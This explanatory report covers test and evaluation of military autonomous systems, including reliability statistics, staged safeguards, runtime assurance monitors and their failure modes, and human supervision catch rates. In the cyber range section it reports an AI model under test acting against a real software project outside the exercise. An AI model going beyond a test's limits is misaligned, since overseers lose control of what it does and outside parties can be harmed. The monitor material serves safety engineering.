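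Earlier trials can still count after an update, but somebody has to argue that they still apply. This is easier if the update changes only the loudspeaker and the engineers can show that the loudspeaker's software cannot affect the steering. It is much harder after they retrain an AI model, because retraining can alter the model's response to any input. The National Academies call for new tests of retrained models in both the old conditions and the newly observed ones.

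A small chance of a bad update can outweigh a long record of good results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much a faulty fix can reduce reliability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an update has introduced a fault that makes the boat pass too close in 1 encounter out of 50. That possibility alone adds an average of 1 close pass per 1,000 encounters, which is all the navy allows.

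### Where testing reaches its limits

Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before self-driving vehicles. Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures in transport aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at that limit, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from each critical system.

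Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for this kind of reliability would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Waiting for a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

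They also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

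Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They considered someone who knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of failing within another period of length t₀. After 60 days without a close pass, the invented boat would have only a 14% chance of going another year without one.

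The same problem affects cars, which fail more often than airliners. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatality per 92 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality before testers could show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) says that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need six weeks, but a fleet of that size is closer to deployment than to a trial.

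Statistical testing is still useful for military systems. The boat's limit of 1 in 1,000 is well within what testing can show, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed for safety. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

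### Using evidence from before the trials

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and they can use that knowledge to respond to these limits. Bayesian methods express it as a probability, called a prior, and update it with the test results. But a convenient prior can be more optimistic than anyone can justify. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal." The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this belief.

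For the invented boat, the design goal might be 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters, and the limit to be demonstrated 1 in 1,000. If the trials produce no failures, the least favourable prior gives a 90% chance that the boat only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it only just misses the limit. A boat at the goal has a 92% chance of completing 830 clean encounters, and a boat at the limit has a 44% chance. The updated confidence is:

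(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) = 0.95

The navy would need 830 clean encounters instead of 2,995. If it started with only 10% confidence in the design goal, it would need about 5,710, so with a weak prior, this method requires more encounters than the zero-failure rule. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, which would need 69 million fatality-free miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

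The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting from the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. A navy buying its first uncrewed patrol boat has no such history. It could point to a contractor's earlier successes, but even if all eight of the contractor's previous products were reliable, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives only a 90% chance that the ninth will be too, if nothing else is known. That figure also assumes the ninth product resembles the other eight.

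A strong prior also increases the extra testing needed after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single fatality raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles under the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. The requirement was 1.15 billion miles under a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely.

Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. They found that beyond a certain point, more clean trials can reduce confidence. A very long run without failures might mean that the system is excellent, or that the tests are too easy or the test equipment isn't detecting failures. If the assessor believes that the system can't be perfect, a problem with the testing eventually becomes the more convincing explanation. A few isolated failures can then be reassuring, because they show that the tests can detect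 failures.

For a simple system that might have no faults at all, confidence stops rising but doesn't fall. An assessor who starts 70% confident that the software is perfect, and sees a 10% chance that its results are positively correlated, can be sure of reaching only about 87.5% confidence under the formula, however long the system runs without failure. Going further would require a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the test equipment.

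### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a rare failure rate. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), plain random sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a relative error of 1%. With importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur. To correct for this, they weight each failure by the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation.

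In the invented harbour, 1 encounter in 100 might involve a kayak. Testers could simulate 10,000 encounters and include a kayak in half of them, which gives each kayak failure a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. If the boat passes too close to 100 kayaks and to nothing else, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 5,000. A plain simulation of the same size would have produced about two failures, too few for a good estimate. The weights let testers estimate how common failures are, which a boundary search does not do.

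Testers must know how often each kind of encounter really occurs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the probability of failure relative to an assumed distribution of traffic conditions. If testers assume that kayaks make up 1% of encounters and the real figure is 5%, the boat's failure rate is five times the estimate. The simulation must also accurately reproduce how the boat fails.

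The sampling must also cover every important kind of failure. A program that learns to look for failures may keep finding one kind, such as kayaks at night, and miss others, such as ferries turning in a strong current. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimation often requires a sampling scheme with several separate peaks, one for each group of failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a formal guarantee. Such guarantees can help with the error from a limited number of runs, but they cannot correct a wrong assumption about the harbour.

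*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of the search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, in a scenario where another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while sensing errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. The methods found rare failures where random testing had found none. This is strong evidence that they help engineers find faults in real products, though finding a failure is easier than measuring how often it will happen.

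### Credit for the design

Some claims become much easier to support if engineers change the design. Zhao and colleagues recommend backing up machine-learning software with a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can check the subsystem by conventional methods, which gives them grounds for a strong prior. If the subsystem stays the same when the main software changes, some of the earlier evidence may remain valid, although the new software can put it in situations it didn't face before.

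Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful design are evidence that a system has no faults at all, not that it has a particular low failure rate. Suppose engineers have examined the lock on the invented boat's gun and judge that it has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If a faulty lock would open by mistake in 1 attempt out of 1,000, the chance of the lock opening by mistake on any given attempt is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. It would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure to support that figure from trials alone.

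The 1% is the weak point, because proofs can contain errors and cover only a model of the lock. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so engineers had little basis for such a number. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability could be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but thought this was unlikely to be practical in every case.

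Designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. On the boat, a physical gun lock that only the supervisor can release would be such a mechanism.

### Growth curves

Developers keep changing an autonomous system while they test it, so programme managers want to know whether it is improving fast enough. The Department of Defense recommends tracking this with growth curves, which engineers have long used for reliability. Testers plot measures such as major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions against time, then fit a statistical model to the trend. The model predicts when the system will reach a suitable level, and managers can see from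 the plot when it is falling behind and needs more work.

For the invented boat, three successive software versions might have 16, 8 and 4 close passes per 1,000 encounters. If the rate keeps halving, the fifth version will have 1 per 1,000. This projection is useful for deciding when to book the test range, but in practice improvement usually slows, because engineers find the most frequent faults first and each later fix removes a rarer one. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from tests of a command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that ratio had risen to 70, so each further improvement was taking proportionally more testing.

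The department warns that testers may choose an unsuitable model, estimate its parameters badly or ignore its assumptions. It adds that simple models may not suit complex systems, and that most models don't account for changes in the environment. If the navy tests the boat's first version in winter and its third in summer, the curve may fall because the weather improved.

Zhao and colleagues tested several growth models on public data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Over 51 months, its cars had 528 disengagements, in which control passed to the human driver. The models gave different predictions of how far the cars would travel before the next disengagement, and most were consistently too high or too low. The researchers then corrected each model for the usual error in its past predictions. After the correction, most of the models gave similar medians of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

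Even a corrected model can't detect a fault in the newest version until that fault causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider growth models useful for planning but unsuitable for deciding whether a system meets a very strict safety requirement. They also warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. The number may fall because the software has improved, or because drivers trust it more and intervene less. A company could also lower the number by encouraging its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

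Extrapolating reliability growth to very low failure rates gives impractically long test times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability aviation requires, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

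The boat's fifth version would still need its own trials, even if the forecast were exactly right. With a true rate of 1 close pass in 1,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without one. The navy should therefore plan to test a version it expects to be several times better than the limit.

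## Running the tests safely on a range

Testers can learn how a system behaves alone only by letting it act alone, before they have evidence that this is safe. In the invented example, the navy has to cut the patrol boat's radio link to find out what the boat does without it, and the boat may then head for the ferry lane.

Test ranges make mistakes less harmful, so testing can begin before mistakes are unlikely. Range staff keep other traffic away, a safety operator can take over, and an automatic monitor can stop the boat at a set boundary. The navy therefore needs much less evidence to let the boat run on a closed stretch of water than to let it patrol a harbour. However, the results are harder to interpret because they reflect how the boat performed with these protections in place.

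### From simulation to fewer safeguards

After simulation, teams usually move to a surrogate platform, a substitute vehicle that is cheaper or better understood. They then run the real system with a safety operator, and remove safeguards only as evidence builds up. For aircraft software, the Department of Defense suggests moving from simulated flight to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft that will use the software in service. Engineers already know how a good surrogate flies and have fitted it with instruments, so if it behaves oddly, they can look for the cause in the new software first.

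A programme can skip a stage if something else provides the protection that stage would have given. DARPA had planned to fly its dogfighting software on smaller aircraft before a full-sized fighter, but it went straight to the X-62A, which carries a safety pilot. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

*The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 British plan by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, shows the usual order in more detail. It describes how to test an autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside crewed jets. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs work for QinetiQ, the company that runs test ranges for the Ministry of Defence.

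| Step | What is real | What protects people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, although the simulation may use data from past trials | No aircraft flies |
| 2 | Other aircraft, whose data feed the autonomous software on a test bench | The software controls no aircraft |
| 3 | The autonomous aircraft | The jet pilots sit in simulators |
| 4 | The autonomous aircraft and the jets | They fly in separate areas, and staff end the flight if they lose control of the autonomous aircraft |
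| 5 | The same aircraft, closer together | The jets stay outside the danger zone of any weapon |

Live flights with the jets begin only when the earlier work has given "the right level of confidence", and somebody has to define that level for each system.

The navy could test the invented boat in the same way, starting with remote-controlled target craft 500 metres away and reducing the distance over several days. The safety operator might first ride on the boat with a hand on the engine switch, then follow in a launch, then watch from ashore. The team should change either the distance or the operator's position, one at a time. If it changes both on the same day, it may not be able to tell which change caused a new problem.

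### How runtime assurance works

A safety operator may react too slowly or lose the radio link, so testers often add an automatic safeguard such as runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches the vehicle and takes over at a set boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

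In that case the system overrode an unconscious person, but the same arrangement can override faulty AI. It has four parts:

- The monitor reads the vehicle's position, speed and other measurements, and sometimes the command that the main controller is about to carry out.
- The boundary marks the last point from which the vehicle can still recover.
- The switch lets the main controller's commands through until the vehicle reaches the boundary, then gives control to the fallback.
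- The fallback is a simple manoeuvre that engineers checked in advance, such as stopping, circling or climbing.

Some designs adjust an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, instead of switching to a fallback. Designers must also decide whether to return control to the main controller as soon as the vehicle is safe or only after a person has examined the problem.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller reaches its decisions, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the AI. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent reason to trust the main controller.

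The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center sponsored a system of this kind for US ranges, called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments). *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) explains how its on-board monitor, the Watchdog, works. Before a test, the test director lists the limits the aircraft must respect and the response to each violation. During the flight, the Watchdog receives the aircraft's measurements and, by radio from a ground station, information about its surroundings. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomous software and sends commands straight to the autopilot. The aircraft might then circle at a holding point while the director decides whether to resume the run, repeat it or move on. A person can also fly the aircraft through its normal radio link.

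At Edwards Air Force Base in California, testers ran ten scenarios with small Lynx aircraft. They put the Watchdog and the autonomous software on separate processors so that a fault in the software couldn't disable the Watchdog. In one scenario, two aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent its position to the other, which flew there and came closer to the first aircraft than the range rules allowed. Both aircraft then abandoned the search and flew to different holding points. Other scenarios covered a lost radio link, manoeuvres beyond the aircraft's own limits (such as banking too steeply), and flight into a forbidden area.

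These runs are good evidence that the Watchdog responds to the kinds of violation on its list. They are weaker evidence that it could contain more advanced AI, because the software it supervised was a stand-in. The name TACE also covers more than one safeguard. A navy range used part of TACE only on the ground, to help the human operator, with no extra processor on the aircraft.

### Where to put the boundary

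A boundary has to mark where the vehicle can still avoid harm, not where the harm occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can stop it in time.

Suppose the invented boat must never enter the ferry lane beside its range. Its watchdog has to stop it at a distance D from the lane:

D = vt + v²/(2a) + e

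Here v is the boat's speed, t is the delay before it starts to slow down, a is the rate at which it slows, and e is the possible error in its measured position.

At 5 knots, the boat moves at 2.6 metres per second. It travels about 10 metres during the 4-second delay, which is 1 second until the watchdog's next check plus 3 seconds for the propeller to reverse. It then slows at 0.16 metres per second squared and stops after another 16 seconds and 21 metres. Adding 5 metres for possible position error makes D 36 metres, so the team might set the trip line 40 metres from the lane. If the team left out the delay, it would calculate D as 26 metres, and with the trip line at that distance the boat could stop 10 metres inside the lane.

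Speed has a larger effect, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 knots, the boat would need about 110 metres to stop. With the trip line still 40 metres from the lane, it could end up 70 metres inside. The watchdog must therefore either recalculate the line as the boat's speed changes or keep the boat below 5 knots.

### How monitors fail

If the boundary is too tight, the monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong. On a stretch of water 400 metres wide, trip lines 150 metres from each side would leave the boat a strip only 100 metres wide. The monitor would often stop the boat while it was steering correctly, and the testers would learn little about how it steers.

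False alarms can also lead people to switch a monitor off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

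A boundary that is too loose lets the vehicle go past the point of recovery. This can happen even if the monitor works as designed, because its designers may have left something out of the calculation. For example, a current of 1 knot towards the ferry lane would carry the invented boat an extra 10 metres during the 20 seconds it takes to stop. The boat would then need 46 metres to stop and would end up 6 metres inside the lane. The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary that depends on many variables, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge.

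A monitor also misses hazards that nobody listed or that its sensors can't detect. The TACE Watchdog gets its information about the surroundings from a ground station, so it can't keep an aircraft away from a stray drone that the station hasn't detected. Faulty sensors can make a monitor dangerous. If Auto GCAS received false information about which way up the aircraft was, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and doesn't take over if that equipment has failed.

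The fallback can fail too, for example if the boat stops in a shipping lane.

Testers can check a monitor by deliberately triggering it. The navy could repeatedly order the boat to steer for the ferry lane, from different directions and in different currents. Under the zero-failure rule, the navy would need 299 successful stops without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails less than once in 100 times.

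### What a trial with safeguards shows

Suppose the boat completes 1,000 encounters on the range without a close pass, but the watchdog has to intervene in 12 of them. Without the watchdog, the boat might have had as many as 12 close passes, which is twelve times the navy's limit of 1 in 1,000. Some of the interventions may have been false alarms, but the testers can't be sure because the watchdog ended those encounters early. A report that the boat "completed 1,000 encounters safely" would be true only of the boat and watchdog together.

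The same reasoning applies to a safety pilot, a fence or an empty range. Tests run with a safeguard in place are evidence about the system with that safeguard. If the navy removes the safeguard in service, it is using an untested system.

If the watchdog never intervened, the trial would be better evidence about the boat alone, but it would provide no evidence that the watchdog works.

Tests often have several layers of safeguards, and a summary can easily omit some. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A runtime monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its area. The test aircraft's own safety system would restrict its speeds and manoeuvres, and switch off the experimental controls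 if the aircraft exceeded those limits. A safety pilot could take over at any time, and would do so if another aircraft came near. The team would fly only by day, in clear weather, and high enough to avoid the ground. A perfect result would therefore not show whether the network could join a formation at night or in traffic.

The Department of Defense notes that officials can accept weaker evidence about the autonomous software if a validated runtime monitor is on board. Figueiredo and colleagues make a similar argument for COMPACT, a British research program that uses fixed rules to limit what an autonomous system may do in each type of airspace and phase of a mission. They argue that because COMPACT's behaviour is predictable, officials could approve COMPACT itself and might not have to test the learning software as rigorously.

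This reasoning is sound as long as the monitor stays on board in service, with the same boundaries and equally good information. That may be hard to arrange, because a monitor on the range may depend on a ground station, and a patrol boat in service may be jammed or out of the station's reach. If the fallback is to stop, an attacker could also trigger it to get past the boat.

Testers can learn more about the unprotected system by letting a monitor record without acting. In a 2015 flight test called Have Raider, an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over, while a human safety pilot provided the main protection against collisions. The navy could do the same with the boat's watchdog and a safety operator. It would see how each encounter ended unless the operator stepped in, but it would still be testing the boat with an operator aboard.

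### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A flights show what testers can learn on a range with several safeguards in place. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated contest. In December 2022, AI programs flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents 12 times in just over two weeks, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The aircraft's safety system allowed one team to change its software after a flight and fly again within hours. DARPA reported no major problems, but some results differed from those in simulation.

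DARPA's dogfighting programme made 21 test flights between that December and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during these flights. The AI first practised defensive manoeuvres, then flew head-on against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision, so a safety pilot would have had to act well before they were that close. The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any point, but never had to during the dogfights.

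This is strong evidence that a test team can fly learning software in a fighter and keep changing it without an accident, but much weaker evidence about the reliability of any one version. The changes averaged more than 4,700 lines per flight, so probably no version flew often. Even 21 flights of the same software without an intervention would rule out only intervention rates above about 13% per flight.

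The early tests also left out much of the work of a combat pilot, such as finding the enemy with real sensors. The Air Force began to address this in April 2026 with a campaign called HAVE HEAT (DefenseScoop, 2026). An AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. It made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

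The intercepts show that the AI can steer in response to what it senses in flight, which simulated targets could not establish. They don't show whether it can tell an enemy from a friend. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel campaign tested AI software from an outside company and improved safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The next upgrade is due to add a radar.

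An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot on board. By February 2026, the defence company Anduril had flown its YFQ-44A with an inert missile. In a company video described by The Aviationist (2026), operators in a control room give the aircraft tasks such as taking off, patrolling between set points, returning to base and landing. This shows that the aircraft can fly an assigned route while carrying a weapon's shape and weight, but gives no evidence that it can choose a target or decide when to fire.

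The X-62A results alone don't show whether the same AI software would be safe on an uncrewed aircraft. Moving the software would change the airframe and remove the safety pilot at the same time, so the team would need to run new trials with a remote operator or a runtime monitor in the pilot's place.

### Digital and shared ranges

The Department of Defense describes a joint digital autonomy range, which is a collection of shared test software rather than a place. It would include AI libraries, validated vehicle models and ready-made runtime monitors, so a team could quickly set up small experiments. It would work best for a family of uncrewed vehicles that use the same software framework. The department's September 2025 guidebook explains the process but leaves details of the available resources to later editions. Each programme would still need its own live trials, because a fault in a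 shared tool can affect every programme that uses it.

QinetiQ has linked simulators to British ranges. In 2017 it connected its site at Farnborough, in southern England, to the Aberporth range in Wales. It later connected Farnborough to the Hebrides range, about 900 kilometres away, and demonstrated that link in March 2019. Both ranges have supported trials of uncrewed systems at sea and in the air. The links let people rehearse a difficult trial with the range staff without travelling there, and let engineers feed real traffic data into their simulations.

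By 2019, the approved links carried data only from live trials to simulators. Sending data the other way is riskier, because a simulated ship can make a real boat turn. But testers have to do this to test a live vehicle against simulated traffic, and QinetiQ expected each such connection to need separate approval. Figueiredo and colleagues describe their own company's facilities, and their paper is better evidence of what the ranges can connect than of how well uncrewed vessels performed there.

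In NSPM-11, the White House told officials to include the US AI test range in a roadmap for computing facilities, due by 3 September 2026. It made the range depend on available funds and did not order officials to build it at once. The memorandum does not specify which systems the range would test, or how, and it is not evidence that the range is already working.

### Cyber ranges

Testers can use the closed network of a cyber range to measure whether attackers get into a system, how long defenders take to notice, which functions stop working and how long recovery takes. A team could send forged stop orders to a copy of the invented boat's software and record whether the copy obeys.

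A closed network usually has fewer users, less traffic and simpler copies of outside services than a real one. Defenders may notice an attack within ten minutes on a quiet range but miss it for days on a busy network. A fault that depends on another company's software update may never appear on the range.

Testers must also make sure the network is closed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber test with internet access switched on, and the AI model being tested acted against a real software project outside the exercise. The institute reported no resulting harm, but the incident shows why a range for AI agents needs a boundary that holds even if the agent ignores or misunderstands the test's limits.

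## Testing whether human supervision works

A safety operator on a test range is there to catch the system's mistakes. If the system is approved to operate with a human on the loop, a supervisor has the same job in service, so the system is allowed to be less reliable than it would have to be alone. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so.

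Having a supervisor present is weak evidence that a system is actually supervised. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to a group of governmental experts as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. Testers therefore need to measure the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that its supervisor notices and corrects in time.

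### What a catch rate is worth

The rate of harm depends on how often the system errs and how many of those errors the supervisor misses:

harm rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the system must cause harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions. If the supervisor catches 90% of errors, she misses one in ten, so the system may err in fewer than 1 in 100 actions. Under the zero-failure rule, it then needs 299 error-free trials instead of 2,995. For the hypothetical patrol boat, which meets 50 vessels a day, this shortens the trials from sixty days to six.

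Testers also need evidence for the 90% figure. By the same rule, if they present 29 errors and she catches them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that her catch rate is above 90%.

Each of the two tests has at most a 5% chance of passing something that misses its limit. The chance that either test makes this mistake is at most 10%, so the joint confidence in the two results is at least 90%. To reach 95% jointly, the navy could run each test at 97.5% confidence, which takes 368 error-free trials and 36 caught errors.

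The same harm limit allows other divisions of the work between the machine and the person:

| Catch rate to show | System errors allowed | Error-free trials needed | Presented errors, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | None |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 29 | 299 |

The last row would be a poor choice for the boat, because the boat could make five mistakes a day and the supervisor would have to watch it almost as closely as if she were steering.

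A more accurate system can also perform worse when paired with a human supervisor. Helmer and colleagues give the example of a 95% reliable system whose errors people struggle to correct. It may do worse than a 90% reliable system that works better with its operator. If the supervisor catches 20% of the first system's errors and 80% of the second's, 4% of the first system's actions lead to harm, compared with 2% of the second's.

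Supervision helps much less when the harm limit is very strict. In the identification trial, the boat's software wrongly flagged 15 of 980 harmless vessels. If the navy accepts no more than one attack on a harmless vessel in 100,000 approaches, the supervisor may approve only about one in 1,500 such false alarms. To show that she meets this limit, she would have to refuse about 4,600 false alarms in a row.

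### Where the arithmetic can fail

The calculation assumes that staged errors resemble real ones. Suppose the supervisor catches 98% of sudden swerves but only half of slow drifts off course. If all 29 staged errors are swerves, because those are easy to program, she has a 56% chance of catching every one. If the boat's real errors are half swerves and half drifts, she catches only 74% of them in service. If the boat makes one error in every 100 encounters, the errors she misses lead to 2.6 close passes per 1,000 encounters, well over the limit.

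Testers can reduce this risk by replaying errors that the boat made in earlier trials, in the proportions in which they occurred. They should also match the weather and light in which each error occurred. If rain causes most of the boat's errors and also blurs the supervisor's camera picture, a catch rate measured on clear days will be too high.

The calculation also assumes that people stay as alert when errors are rare as when they are frequent. A test team might stage 29 errors in an afternoon, but a boat that errs once in 100 encounters makes a mistake only every two days. Presenting 29 errors at that pace would take 58 days, almost as long as the 60-day trial that supervision was supposed to replace. Ten supervisors in simulators could complete the test in about six days, as long as each still sits through the quiet periods.

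Better software can make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the boat's error rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the share of errors the supervisor caught fell from 90% to 50%, the harm rate would only halve.

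The formula leaves out harm that the supervisor causes. Helmer and colleagues note that evaluations often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right. Suppose the supervisor orders a needless stop in 1 in 100 encounters, and 1 in 10 of those stops leaves the boat in another vessel's path. This adds one dangerous encounter per 1,000, which equals the whole allowance. Testers therefore have to mix normal encounters with the staged errors and count wrong interventions as well as missed ones.

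### What testers measure

The catch rate measures how often supervision works, but not why it fails. Manual 5000.101 requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. The Department of Defense lists the user's ability to predict the system and react to surprises, usability, the quality of instructions, response time and workload as factors to evaluate. It wants testers to check users' predictions even when the system leaves its expected performance envelope, because that is when a supervisor is most likely to be needed.

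Two of the manual's terms need care. It defines response time as how quickly the system responds to inputs, and workload as how much work the system can handle. Elsewhere it counts the human as part of the system, but a test team could report both figures without ever timing a person. For the patrol boat, the team could measure supervision as follows:

| Measure | How to take it | What a poor result suggests |
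|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Seconds from the first visible sign of an error to the supervisor's first reaction | A poor display, a missing alarm or lost attention |
| Time to act | Seconds from that reaction until the boat receives her order | Awkward controls, doubt about her authority or a slow link |
| Workload | Catch rate while she watches one, two and four boats | Too many boats for one person |
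| Prediction | Freeze the screen and ask what the boat will do next | She doesn't understand how the boat behaves |
| Reaction to surprises | Stage a fault that her training didn't cover | She knows the drills but can't handle anything else |

The times are useful only when compared with the time available. At 5 knots the boat covers 2.6 metres a second, and it needs about 31 metres to stop. If it heads for a moored yacht 200 metres away, the supervisor has about 46 seconds to notice and send the order if the boat is to stop at least 50 metres from the yacht. If the yacht doesn't show up on her screen until the boat is 100 metres away, she has about 7 seconds.

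Workload also reduces the time a supervisor has to react. A supervisor who watches four boats in turn, for 15 seconds each, may go 45 seconds without looking at a given boat. If a mistake begins just after she looks away, she has almost no time left to react when she looks back, even if she is alert and the display is excellent.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers of on-the-loop systems to check whether the system detects a problem and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. It also recommends measuring performance under stress and fatigue. The department wants more than questionnaires about how users felt, but it admits that measures of human-autonomy teams are immature and that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex operation.

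### Handovers and missing interventions

A supervisor who performs well while watching may still struggle when she has to take control. Suppose a swimming race blocks the patrol route and the boat signals her to steer around it. Testers need to know whether the signal comes early enough, whether she realises that she is now in control, and how long she takes to locate the swimmers. They should trigger the signal while she is busy with another boat, because a supervisor who expects it will take over faster.

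Handing control back to the boat can fail too. The supervisor may think the boat has resumed its patrol while it is still waiting for her, or she may keep steering after the boat has taken back control. Testers can record who has control at each moment according to the boat's system, ask the supervisor who she thinks has it, and count the disagreements.

Testers must also try requests for help that nobody answers, as with the cargo vehicle at the roadworks. The boat's lost-link rule makes it anchor when the radio signal disappears, but if the signal is good and the supervisor has left her desk, the boat may wait indefinitely in a shipping lane. It needs a time limit for unanswered requests and a safe action to take when that limit passes. These trials don't need a supervisor, so the team can run hundreds of them.

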